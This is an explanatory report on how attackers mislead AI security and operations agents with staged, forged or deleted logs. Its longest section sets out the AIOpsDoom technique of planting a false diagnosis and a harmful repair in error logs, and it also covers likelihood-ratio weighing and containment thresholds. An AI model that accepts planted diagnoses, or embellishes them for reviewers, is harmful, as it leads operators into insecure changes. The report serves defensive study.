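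Suppressing a record usually takes administrator rights on the machine that writes it. When a record is missing, an agent may conclude that nothing happened, or it may notice the gap and fill it with a guess. Deletion can also make harmless activity look malicious. An intruder who erased the record of a legitimate scheduled task could remove the only evidence for an innocent explanation and lead a system like AgentSOC to isolate a healthy machine.

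An attacker can also mislead an agent with records that are accurate in every field, by staging the events they describe. For example, an attacker can deliberately fail to log in a thousand times, and the log will accurately record each failure. The best-studied attack on language model agents through telemetry combines staged events with attacker-written text.

### An outsider causes the fault and supplies the explanation

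In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which keep online services running. An alert activates the agent, which reads telemetry, looks for the cause of the fault and submits a diagnosis with a proposed repair. A person or another agent then carries out the repair. A SOC agent does much the same work, but it looks for intruders as well as faults.

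The attacker has no account on the system. He doesn't know which model the agent uses, which of his inputs the application will log, or whether a person reviews the agent's proposals. He can only browse the public site and scan it for details such as the type of web server.

The attacker first chooses a change that would help him, such as a downgrade to a version of a program with a known security hole. He then writes a short text in two parts. The first, which Pasquini and colleagues call the lead, gives a plausible but false cause for the errors the agent will see. The second, the body, recommends a repair that seems to follow from that cause and makes the change the attacker wants.

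The attacker gets this text into the telemetry by sending requests that are meant to fail, since error records often quote the input that caused them. Pasquini and colleagues automated this with a tool called AIOpsDoom. Its crawler lists the places where the site accepts input. Its fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, then puts the text into one field after another and requests pages that don't exist. It shuffles the requests, since an agent often reads only the most recent entries.

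The same failures can activate the agent. In the main tests, an alert fired when an application returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds, and the fuzzer could easily cause that many. So the attacker produces the symptoms and the alert as well as the explanation. When the agent starts work, the metrics and logs correctly show a surge of errors and failed requests, but the attacker's explanation for them is false.

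### Adversarial reward-hacking

Pasquini and colleagues call this technique "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking usually means that an AI system scores well on its task through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, as when a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The shortcut is normally an accident of how the task was set up, but in this attack an outsider plants it. The agent has to submit a cause and a repair, and the planted text contains both, so the agent can submit them without further work.

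The term is a little misleading, because the tests don't show that the models were pursuing a reward. The models had finished training, and they may simply have accepted a false answer because it had the form of the answer they were looking for.

In a preprint of August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues contrast planting false telemetry with ordinary prompt injection, which tries to replace the agent's task. Developers train models to detect injected orders that conflict with the user's request. A planted diagnosis creates no such conflict, since the user asked for a repair and the agent delivers one, so the attack works if the agent accepts the text as true.

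The tests can't fully separate belief in the planted text from obedience to it, because the text in the main example ended with a repair worded as an order. The invented operating procedures in Shah's *LogJack* raised the same difficulty. But the order only makes sense as the solution to the problem described just before it, and the agents presented it that way.

### The web server example

The main example uses SocialNet, a demonstration social network with more than twenty services. The agent ran on GPT-4o and used Flash, a design that supervises its workflow and lets it learn from past failures. AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests to the application, leaving 29 records that contained the attacker's text. The researchers counted these records afterwards, since a real attacker couldn't have seen them.

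One of the requests tried to follow a nonexistent user, with the attacker's diagnosis in place of the username. The server logged an error saying that no such user was registered. The diagnosis blamed the site's missing-page errors on the web server's support for encryption. It recommended adding a package source chosen by the attacker and upgrading the server from it. Anyone who controls a package source can run their own code on machines that install from it.

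The agent took six steps. It listed the available metrics, then read figures on network transmission errors, dropped packets and memory use. At the fifth step it read the web server's logs, which contained the planted text. At the sixth it read the traces, which record the paths of individual requests between services. It then named the encryption problem as the root cause and recommended the attacker's package source and upgrade.

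An experienced engineer would have had good reasons to doubt that an encryption mismatch was causing the missing-page errors. A server sends that kind of error only after the connection is working, so a mismatch would normally have kept the visitor from receiving one. A username is also an odd place to find repair advice. The errors actually occurred because somebody was requesting pages that didn't exist.

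The agent also made the false diagnosis more convincing. It looked up the web server's exact name and version, which the planted text didn't contain, and stated that this version was outdated and lacked the necessary support. A reviewer who checked the version number would find it correct and might conclude that the agent had investigated properly, although the number shows only what software was installed, not why pages were missing.

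Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often added such details. They warn that these could help a harmful repair get past human and automated reviewers, but they didn't test this. The warning is plausible because the agent used its inside access to fill in the attacker's story, including some details he couldn't have known.

### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times, for 180 trials in all. The repairs were adding the attacker's package source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting, for example by switching a service's health checks from an encrypted to an unencrypted connection. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials.

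| What varied | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade | 93% |
| | New package source | 88% |
| | Weaker setting | 88% |

ReAct, a simpler design than Flash, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Their two-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance, so Flash's extra supervision seems to have given little protection. The difference between the models is more likely to be real. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the planted records looked broken and had no reason to contain such advice. Even so, Flash with GPT-4.1 adopted the harmful repair in 82.2% of trials.

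The applications differed mainly in what they recorded. In HotelReservation, an outside attacker could insert text only into web addresses recorded in traces. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which made the text hard to read. AstronomyShop collected a lot of telemetry that the attacker couldn't influence, so the agent sometimes never came across the attacker's text.

More planted records did not always make the attack more successful. On average, AIOpsDoom produced about 22 tainted records per 100 requests on HotelReservation and fewer than 6 on AstronomyShop, yet the attack succeeded more often on AstronomyShop. A few readable records seem to be more effective than many garbled ones. The SocialNet average was about 75 per 100 requests, far above the 29 from 120 requests in the example, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

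In the researchers' breakdown of 20 failed attacks, the agent recognised an attack in only four. In nine, the text never reached the agent, and in seven, the agent ignored the text or followed it only in part. (The breakdown lists two more failures for HotelReservation than the 82% success rate implies.) Runs in which the agent never saw the text, or couldn't read it, don't show that it could resist a better-placed copy.

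A trial counted as a success if the agent's final proposal matched the attacker's intended repair. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent gave the harmful advice, not how often a SOC or an operations team would have followed it.

The attack also worked without an alert. In a smaller test, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on a schedule and asked it to find and fix any anomaly. The telemetry already contained the attacker's errors, and the agent adopted the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs. A SOC would also use an agent without an alert to hunt for intrusions that no rule has flagged.

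### The comparison with ordinary injection

To test whether the false diagnosis mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten stock prompt injections and kept a harmful repair at the end. They delivered the text the same way, to a ReAct agent on GPT-4o investigating SocialNet, which they had found to be the easiest target. They also switched off the optional safety filters around the model so they couldn't block the injections before the model read them.

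None of the injections succeeded. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually related to the surge of errors, and in 3.6% it ran out of steps. These percentages fit 28 runs, although trying ten injections three times each should have given 30.

GPT-4o could recognise an attack in a log when the attack was obvious. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar split between obvious and less obvious attacks in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Testing only with blunt orders would have made both models look safe.

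The score of zero makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because several of the stock injections were absurd in a server log. One was written as a message from a novelist researching a break-in, and another was a request for a villain's speech in a role-playing game. The stock injections also lacked the false diagnosis that made the repair seem relevant. A fairer test would keep the diagnosis and the repair the same and change only whether the text opened by ordering the agent to drop its task. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the effect came from the diagnosis and how much from leaving out the suspicious opening.

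Filters that look for prompt injection also missed most or all of the planted diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. This is unsurprising, because the filters are trained to find attempts to take over a model, and a wrong diagnosis uses the same vocabulary as a correct one.

### What the 90% leaves open

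The tests used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 did better, and in Shah's tests of April 2026 the two Claude models recognised most of the planted commands in cloud logs. A current model would probably fall for this attack less often. But nobody appears to have published a rerun of AIOpsDoom on one, and recognising planted commands is a different skill from doubting a plausible diagnosis.

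The applications also had no real fault, so the agent could find only the errors the attacker caused and had no true explanation to weigh against the attacker's. During a real outage or intrusion, the agent would also see evidence of what actually happened. That evidence might protect the agent, or it might make a lie that fits it more believable. The experiments don't test either possibility.

The agents were poor at diagnosis even without an attacker. To get a baseline for their defence, AIOpsShield, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of twelve tasks from a standard benchmark, using unaltered telemetry. It succeeded in half of the 36 runs but failed all nine that asked for an analysis of the cause. An agent that rarely finds a cause itself may be especially likely to accept one already written in the telemetry. If so, better diagnosis would make agents somewhat more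 resistant to this attack, even without security training.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the technique to work on SOC agents, which read similar records with similar tools, but they did not test any. A SOC agent should be more suspicious, because its job is to assume that someone may be attacking. Its usual mistakes would also differ. An attacker would probably give it a harmless explanation for the attacker's own activity, and the "repair" might be a new exception to an alert rule.

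### Earlier attacks on defenders that learn by trial and error

Attacks that mislead an automated defender through its observations predate language model agents. Researchers first studied them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) describes a defender that learns to protect a critical server while keeping as many other machines as possible connected to it. The attacker knows only part of the network and tampers with the defender's view of it during training, so that the defender learns to choose the wrong actions.

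In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) reasoned that cryptography can protect the integrity of logs and databases. They were more worried about an attacker who leaves the stored data alone and generates misleading observations by acting on machines he has already compromised. He must work out which observation would push the defender's behaviour furthest in the direction he wants, then find actions on the network that are likely to produce it. For the second step, the researchers proposed a program that models the network's random behaviour and estimates which sequences of events best explain a given observation.

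Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas returned to the subject in 2025, in *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*. Pasquini and colleagues describe the attacker in that work as having already compromised part of the system and steering a reinforcement-learning defender by creating or altering signals, such as logs and alerts, at will.

Both this work and that of Molina-Markham and colleagues assume an attacker who is already inside. AIOpsDoom drops that assumption, and it can do so largely because the defender it attacks is a language model. A reinforcement-learning defender typically receives a fixed set of measurements, so an attacker has to arrange events until the measurements form a misleading pattern. A language model also reads free text, so an outsider can write down the conclusion he wants it to reach.

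### Language model agents with forged or deleted records

Few tests give language model agents forged or deleted records, and none quite measures deception. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in the preprint *HunterAgent*. They asked several systems to reconstruct the chain of events between an alert and a later point in an attack, using three public datasets and one of their own. They suppressed 30% of the relevant log records and also imitated intruders who falsify the record of which program started another or change the times on files, so the tests mixed missing records with altered ones.

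One of the systems was a ReAct agent running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with six tools for searching the records. It recovered 78% to 81% of the true links in the attacks, but it also filled gaps in the evidence with invented links, and roughly half of the links it reported were false. Between 56% and 62% of its reconstructed paths included at least one impossible step, such as a program running before another program had finished writing it to disk. Two older systems without language models reported almost no false links but recovered only 19% to 39% of the true ones.

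The invented steps can't all be attributed to deletion, because Zhao and colleagues give no result for the same agent with intact logs. GPT-4o might have invented many of the same steps anyway. A comparison at several levels of deletion would have shown how much deletion contributed, but they ran one only for HunterAgent, their own system. In HunterAgent, a language model proposes each step and a fixed program looks for a surviving record that confirms it. When 70% of the records were missing, 95.7% of HunterAgent's investigations reached their limit on unsupported steps and stopped with a statement that the evidence was insufficient.

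Zhao and colleagues tested forged records only on HunterAgent. They added false records of network connections, amounting to 5% of a day's traffic records, to make it accept links that never existed. The share of paths with an impossible step rose from 7.0% to 14.6%, and the share of reported links that were true fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. But the forgeries targeted the fixed program that confirms steps, so the result mostly shows that an attacker can fool a checking program by writing the records it checks against. It is little evidence of whether a language model would have believed the forgeries.

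The only evidence from newer models concerns missing records. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, on reconstructed intrusions. Each agent received three leads, only one of which came from the intrusion, and had to report what the attacker did and cite the records that proved it. In one condition, the researchers deleted enough records to make one chosen action impossible to prove. As a control, they deleted the same number of harmless background records.

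The deletions did no clear damage to the rest of the investigation. With complete logs, the reports properly supported 145 of the other actions, counting each action once per model. After the targeted deletion, they still supported 115 of those (79%). In the control, they still supported 60 of 81 (74%). The two comparisons cover somewhat different intrusions, but the similar losses suggest that most of the change was ordinary variation between runs. GPT-6 Astra kept 22 of its 23 supported actions after the targeted deletion.

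These scores measure whether an agent found and cited the surviving evidence, not whether it noticed the gap or concluded that the deleted action never happened. An analyst who found an action missing from a report also couldn't tell whether an intruder had erased the evidence or the agent had left the action out, because the reports were incomplete even with full logs. GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions but cited enough in its reports for only 50.8%.

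An intruder who disables one log source may hide more evidence than that source contained. With complete logs, an agent running on the model MiniMax-M3 found the records that proved which program had created a suspicious file. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs, those records were still available, but the agent searched for web-access logs that no longer existed and never found the proof. A single run can't show how often this happens.

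The case that would matter most to the finance company is an invented login history. No published experiment appears to have given a language model agent several weeks of false but ordinary-looking logins and measured whether it closed the alert.

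## How much should an agent believe a record the attacker could have written?

An agent often finds a record that would explain an alert away, such as a note that the activity is approved maintenance. The agent can weigh that record by asking how often it would turn up if the harmless explanation were true, and how often if it were false. This works better than a blanket rule, because an agent that believes every such record lets an intruder close the case by writing one, and an agent that ignores everything an intruder might have written loses much of its evidence.

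The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence under one explanation divided by the probability of seeing it under a rival explanation. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a paper on identifying who wrote a text, gives the rule that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio.

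### The same words in two places

The numbers in this example are invented. An alert reports an administrator's tool running on a server at night. In this security operations centre, 20% of such alerts turn out to be approved maintenance and the rest are attacks, so the odds of maintenance are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

The agent finds a change record, the form staff file before they alter a system. Filing one requires a verified login and a manager's approval. If such a record exists in 90% of maintenance cases and 1% of attacks, finding it multiplies the odds of maintenance by 90, from 0.25 to 22.5, which raises the probability of maintenance to about 96%.

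Now suppose the agent finds the same words in a field that anyone can write. Staff leave such a note in 30% of maintenance cases, but attackers leave one in 60% of attacks because it helps them. The ratio of these rates is 0.5, so the chance of maintenance falls to about 11%. The table gives the counts for 1,000 alerts, including those where the agent finds no note.

| What the agent finds | Maintenance cases (of 200) | Attacks (of 800) | Chance of maintenance |
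|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated change record | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| No authenticated change record | 20 | 792 | 2% |
| The same words in an open field | 60 | 480 | 11% |
| No such words in an open field | 140 | 320 | 30% |

The wording is identical in both places, so an agent that judges only the text can't distinguish a 96% chance of maintenance from an 11% chance. If the agent finds both the open note and the authenticated record, and the two are independent, the chance of maintenance is still about 92%.

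A SOC will rarely know these rates, and the 60% is a guess about attackers' habits. If attackers left notes in only 10% of attacks, a note would raise the chance of maintenance, but only to 43%, which is too low to close the alert. The rate would also rise once attackers learned that agents believed such notes. The rate for the authenticated record should be steadier, because forging that record requires a stolen account.

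"Attack" also covers several possibilities. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) averages the probability of the evidence over all the explanations on each side, weighted by how plausible each one is. The 1% in the example could mean that one attack in a hundred involves an intruder who controls the accounts needed to file and approve a change. If the SOC learned that someone had phished an approver last week, it might raise that figure to 10%. The same authenticated record would then give a 69% chance of maintenance instead of 96%.

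The method also lets the investigator add an overlooked explanation to the right side, adjust the weights and recalculate. An agent reading telemetry is most likely to overlook the possibility that someone forged the record, and careful reasoning about the other explanations won't make up for leaving it out.

### Several records, one author

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of several records only if the records are independent under each explanation. Suppose a workstation holds a scheduled task, an earlier administrator login and an installation log, all of which suggest maintenance. Each appears in 80% of maintenance cases and 20% of attacks, so each has a ratio of 4. An agent that started from the same 20% chance of maintenance and multiplied the three ratios would get a combined ratio of 64, which raises the chance of maintenance to 94%.

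But an intruder with administrator rights on the workstation can forge all three as easily as one. If forgers always plant the full set, and real maintenance also leaves the full set, all three records appear together in 80% of maintenance cases and 20% of attacks. The ratio is still 4 and the chance of maintenance is 50%, so the three records count as only one piece of evidence.

An agent should therefore treat all the records that one party could have written as a single piece of evidence. In the finance case, the PowerShell history and the list of scheduled tasks count as one piece because both are on the workstation, while the login server's Kerberos record counts separately. Summaries by other agents add no further evidence if they are all based on the workstation's logs.

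*Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) analyses a similar problem in systems whose components check one another for corruption. If a checker sends copies of its finding along separate paths, an attacker who wants to hide the finding may have to corrupt more components. How much this helps depends on the weakest path, since an extra copy adds little work for the attacker if the component carrying it is easy to take over.

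Sources also differ in how easily an intruder can alter them. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) proposes a framework for comparing sources on this point. An agent could use such a comparison to decide which log to consult first.

Independent records can also expose a lie when they disagree. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) gives the example of an electronic door lock that records each new user in both a log and a database. An intruder who deleted only the log entry would leave a user in the database with no record of having been added. Neale had earlier found 27 published techniques for recognising tampering, but none had a public implementation that practitioners could use.

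The agent's own notes need similar care. *A Formal Approach to Analyzing Cyber-Forensics Evidence* (2018) proposes a logic that separately represents the reported event and its source, the analyst's interpretation, and how far the analyst trusts each source. An agent that kept its notes this way could find and reopen every conclusion that relied on records from a workstation it later learned was compromised. It could also show a human reviewer who might have written each record.

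### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a value computed from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Similarly, tamper-evident logs attach to each record a tag that an intruder can't recompute without a secret key.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) tests one such system, Nitro, against two attacks from earlier research. In one, an exploit triggers 25 operating-system calls that an investigator would want to see, and the researchers keep only a random number of the earliest ones, as if an intruder had cut the log short. The other uses a set of tampered logs from an earlier study. In all 20 repetitions of the experiments, Nitro detected the alteration and identified the intact records.

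Tags protect records only once the system has applied them. A false note in a browser identifier gets a valid tag because the visitor did send those words, but the note is still false. An intruder who controls a machine can also feed false events to its logging software before the system tags them.

Signing a record earlier leaves fewer chances to change it. In one design in the layered attestations paper, the component that makes a measurement signs it before passing it through the component under suspicion. But whoever relies on the record still has to trust the signer. *SecLaaS* (2013), a design for keeping cloud logs as evidence, assumes that the cloud provider may be dishonest and could remove records, plant false ones or change their order to protect a guilty customer or frame an honest one.

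The authenticated change record in the illustration has the same limits. It proves which accounts filed and approved the change, but not that the activity in the alert is the approved work. The agent has to compare the machine, time and account in the record with those in the alert. Even then, an authentic and accurate record could mislead the agent, because an intruder who can read the maintenance calendar could attack the scheduled server during its approved window.

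### How much evidence agents collect

An agent can weigh only the evidence it has found. APTInvestBench (Wang and colleagues, September 2026), whose deletion test was mentioned earlier, measures how much evidence agents find and how much of it they report.

Wang and colleagues screened 6,217 reports on advanced persistent threats, which are long, targeted intrusions, and built 56 synthetic reconstructions from a selection of them. The reconstructions contain 16.4 million log records, and fewer than 0.07% of these belong to the attacks. Besides the deletion test and its control, an agent may receive all the telemetry, only endpoint records, only network records, logs with short retention periods, or a sample of the network records. This gives 370 cases.

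For each attack action, the researchers listed the combinations of records that would prove it. With full telemetry, 70.1% of the provable actions need at least two records. For example, a file-creation record may identify the program that created the file only by a number, so the agent also needs the record that links the number to a program. The agent has acquired sufficient evidence if its searches return every record in one of these combinations, and has cited that evidence if the activities in its report refer to those records.

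The main comparison tested eleven models on ten of the 56 reconstructions, with every model running in the same agent software, OpenAI's Codex. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited it for 25.0%. The table gives each model's results across all seven conditions.

| Model | Sufficient evidence acquired | Sufficient evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
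| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1-HS | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5-HS | 22.3% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-HS | 29.1% | 9.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |

Four older MiniMax models lower the averages, so 44.3% understates what a SOC could get from the best model. But even GPT-6 Astra left more than half of the provable actions without sufficient citations. If a report doesn't cite the records behind a claim, a reviewer can't easily check who could have written them.

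Wang and colleagues also compared full telemetry with endpoint records alone, counting only actions that the agent could prove in both conditions. The share of actions with sufficient citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 44 of the 124 actions that the agent had proved with full telemetry (35.5%) lost sufficient citations, while 37 others gained them, so the agent proved different parts of the intrusions in each condition. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's searches never returned enough evidence, and in the other 12 it retrieved the evidence but didn't cite it properly.

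Much of the 35.5% could be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the smaller set of logs. The control for the deletion test removed only harmless records, and even so about a quarter of the proved actions lost their support, though on a somewhat different set of intrusions. Such variation would still be a problem for a SOC, because which part of an intrusion a report proves would depend partly on luck.

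APTInvestBench varies which records are available but doesn't test agents on false ones. The available records all fit the reconstructed events, so an agent would lose no points for believing everything it read. The main score also doesn't check whether the agent interpreted the records correctly. OpenSec measures whether agents gather evidence before they act, but APTInvestBench can't because it doesn't ask them to contain an attack.

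### Silence from a blocked machine

The instructions in APTInvestBench warn agents that an empty search doesn't prove an alert false, because the SOC may not have kept the record. An agent needs the same caution after containment, when it must decide whether the lack of new alerts means the intruder has gone.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines under attack from an automated intruder. Two defenders were trained by reinforcement learning, one followed hand-written rules, and one did nothing, for comparison. None was a language model. The three active defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic with other parts of the network.

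In the first version, blocking a machine cut it off from every other part of the network, including the part that collected alerts. The defender then received no more alerts from that machine and couldn't see any activity on it. The block didn't stop traffic between the machine and its immediate neighbours, so an intruder could have carried on there unseen. The researchers later changed the block to let alerts through.

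Such silence is weak evidence of safety. If the block itself stops the alerts, the machine will be silent whether or not the intruder is still active, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing. Silence is informative only to the extent that an active intruder would be likely to set off an alert that reached the SOC. This problem would affect a language model just as much, because the fault was in the network rather than in the defender's reasoning.

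Other faults in the same experiment produced false reassurance without any deception. The machine where the attacks began had no monitoring software, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. The defenders' software also assumed that every action had succeeded, although some commands never ran because a queue was full. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking the network to confirm each action, but note that this is difficult when the action is switching a machine off. A SOC can also trigger a harmless test event on a monitored machine and check that the alert arrives. This would reveal a broken connection, but not an intruder who lets the test alert through and suppresses the alerts from his own activity.

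### Comparing predicted and observed alerts

An agent can also predict what it should see next and compare the prediction with what it actually sees. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a response planner that works this way, built on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model further trained on incident data.

The planner starts with an assumption about the attacker's tactic, such as stealing credentials. It proposes three actions, simulates three possible recoveries for each, and chooses the action with the shortest expected recovery. It also predicts the class and priority of the next alerts. If the alerts that arrive differ significantly from its predictions, it stops following the plan. GPT-5.2 then compares the predicted and observed alerts and proposes another tactic, and the planner makes a new plan.

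This check can detect an honest mistake. If the planner assumes malware is spreading but the alerts point to stolen passwords, the mismatch gives it a reason to reconsider before taking more unsuitable actions. The check could also reveal an action that failed, or a clumsy forgery that doesn't fit the expected pattern.

Gao and colleagues tested the check on incidents from four datasets. Recovery took an average of 10.3 time units with the check and 12.62 without it. Each action counted as one unit, plus another if GPT-5.2 rated it unnecessary, and a plan that never reached recovery scored 20. GPT-5.2 had also helped to revise the plans, so the improvement depends partly on its ratings of plans it had helped to write.

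The comparison is also quite loose. Before full planning, the planner accepts a tactic if more than a set share of the predicted kinds of alert, for example 60%, appear in the log. If it predicted two kinds and the log contained those two and eight others, the tactic would still get a perfect score. Its predictions were also weakest for normal activity, where they scored 0.57 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common groups of attack tactics. The check may therefore be least reliable when the agent has to decide whether an event is harmless.

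The check fails if the false observations match the prediction. Suppose the planner isolates a workstation and expects the serious alerts to stop. If an intruder suppresses those alerts, the planner sees what it expected and moves on to the next stage of recovery. The intruder doesn't need to see the prediction, because any defender hopes for fewer serious alerts after containment. The faulty block in the cyber range would have produced the same match without the intruder doing anything. In both cases, the planner would see the same thing whether or not its action had worked.

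A mismatch could also help an attacker. The instructions to GPT-5.2 require it to choose a new tactic from a fixed list of attack tactics that has no option for false alerts. An intruder who forged alerts typical of another tactic might therefore lead the planner to abandon a correct assumption. Gao and colleagues report no test with forged alerts, so both weaknesses are inferences from the design.

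The check would be stronger if at least one prediction concerned a record that the intruder couldn't write. For example, after isolating a workstation, the agent could predict that nearby network equipment will record no further traffic from it. If the equipment still recorded connections from the workstation but the workstation's own logs showed none, the agent would know that the isolation had failed and would have reason to distrust those logs.

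## What happens to incident response when the agent is wrong?

A wrong conclusion causes damage only when the SOC acts on it or fails to act because of it. In the finance case, a deceived agent could close the alert while the phisher is still active, isolate a machine he never accessed, or repair the workstation in a way that lets him back in.

### Three errors and their results

If the agent wrongly closes the alert, the phisher still has the analyst's password and a route to the database server. He can copy data, add an account that will survive a password change, and delete the records of what he did. By the time another alert reopens the case, the SOC has more machines to clean and may have fewer logs to work from. In Pandey and Bhujang's undefended set-up, forged administrator's notes led GPT-4o-mini to make this error on 68% of malicious entries.

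An intrusion can grow quickly when the defender misses it. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) set attacking agents against defending agents on cyber ranges, which are realistic practice networks. In one run, the attacker took over eight machines and the whole Windows domain (the system that manages accounts and permissions across a network) in 84 minutes, and the defender never detected it. Nobody had deceived that defender, but an agent that believed a false explanation would leave an intruder just as free to continue.

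If the agent isolates a harmless machine, the harm is immediate and easy to see. One employee can't work, or a whole department can't if the machine is a server. Analysts then have to review the decision and restore the machine, which takes time away from pursuing the real intruder. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) warns that attackers could plant text in malicious files and emails to provoke false containment. That would let them take a company's service offline without breaking into it.

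A repair that weakens security can take longest to discover, because the SOC believes it has solved the problem. In the AIOpsDoom attack, an agent recommended installing software from the attacker's package source. An agent can also make this kind of error without an attacker's influence. In another run by Balassone and colleagues, the defender hardened the Windows workstations with a script that left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacker found and used it.

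One error can also hide another. If the agent isolates the wrong workstation and reports the intrusion as contained, an employee can't work, and the SOC has less reason to keep looking for the intruder, who is still active.

### How a false summary spreads the error

Suppose the agent closes the finance alert and writes in its one-line summary that the head of IT approved the access. The next analyst or agent will probably read the summary before the logs, and perhaps instead of them. The monthly report will count the alert as a false alarm. If the SOC keeps a memory of past cases, as AgentSOC is designed to do, this case will be a precedent for treating the access as normal when a later alert involves the same account and server. By then, a filter that scans telemetry for the forged comment won't help, because the claim will be in the agent's own notes.

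False entries in memory can also distort an agent's estimate of how common attacks are. Suppose a SOC has handled ten alerts of one type, four of them real attacks, and the agent wrongly closed three of the four. Its memory shows one attack in ten, so it will start the next case assuming a 10% chance of an attack instead of 40%.

No published experiment appears to have followed a planted falsehood through a SOC's summaries and memory. The closest evidence concerns accidental errors. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports that in sessions of more than eight hours, an attacking agent's history approached the limit of what its model could read at once. The agent's software then replaced older messages with a summary that left out passwords and scan results the agent had already found, so the agent scanned the same machines again and repeated routes it had already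 tried. A defending agent with the same fault could lose the finding that a particular machine was compromised.

The researchers reduced the loss by having agents save their findings in a separate file for each machine, but these files also preserve any errors in the findings. In the later study, Balassone and colleagues told both attackers and defenders to keep such files for their teammates, so a mistaken entry about one machine could mislead every agent that read it.

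The same study also used a language model to write a report on each run from the raw logs, including a timeline and the final state of every machine. A human supervisor then compared the report with the logs and corrected it. The study doesn't give the number of corrections, so it provides little evidence of how reliable such reports are. A supervisor can only make these corrections if the original logs still exist and they read them. If the logs have expired or the intruder has deleted them, the agent's summary may be the only account left.

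### The threshold for containment

An agent that waits for certainty will usually act too late, so it needs a rule for how likely an attack must be before containment is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a machine is under attack, D the cost of containing it if it is harmless, and L the loss that timely containment averts if the attack is real. Containment is worth it on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

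p × L > (1 − p) × D

Rearranged, this becomes:

p > D / (D + L)

In terms of odds, the rule is simpler still: contain when the odds of an attack exceed D divided by L.

In an invented example with arbitrary units, isolating a harmless workstation causes 40 units of harm, isolating a harmless critical server causes 240, and containing an attack on either machine in time prevents 160. The agent initially gives each machine a 10% chance of being under attack. An outsider then stages a burst of failed logins, which the agent considers four times as likely during an attack as during normal operation. This raises the agent's odds of an attack from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

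| | Workstation | Critical server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongful containment (D) | 40 | 240 |
| Loss averted by timely containment (L) | 160 | 160 |
| Threshold | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of attack before the false signal | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of attack after the false signal | 31% | 31% |
| Decision | Contain | Keep investigating |

The same modest false claim gets the workstation isolated but not the server. The attacker needs a signal that multiplies the odds by more than 2.25 to get the workstation isolated, and by more than 13.5 for the server. But he can repeat the weaker claim against other workstations. Wrongly isolating six workstations does as much harm as wrongly isolating one server, and a rule that considers each machine separately doesn't account for the cumulative harm.

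A high threshold protects against false alarms, but it also makes it easier to talk the agent out of containing a real attack. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of an attack at 70% on each machine, and the attacker plants a reassuring note that halves the odds, lowering the chance to 54%. The agent still isolates the workstation but no longer isolates the server, which has the higher threshold.

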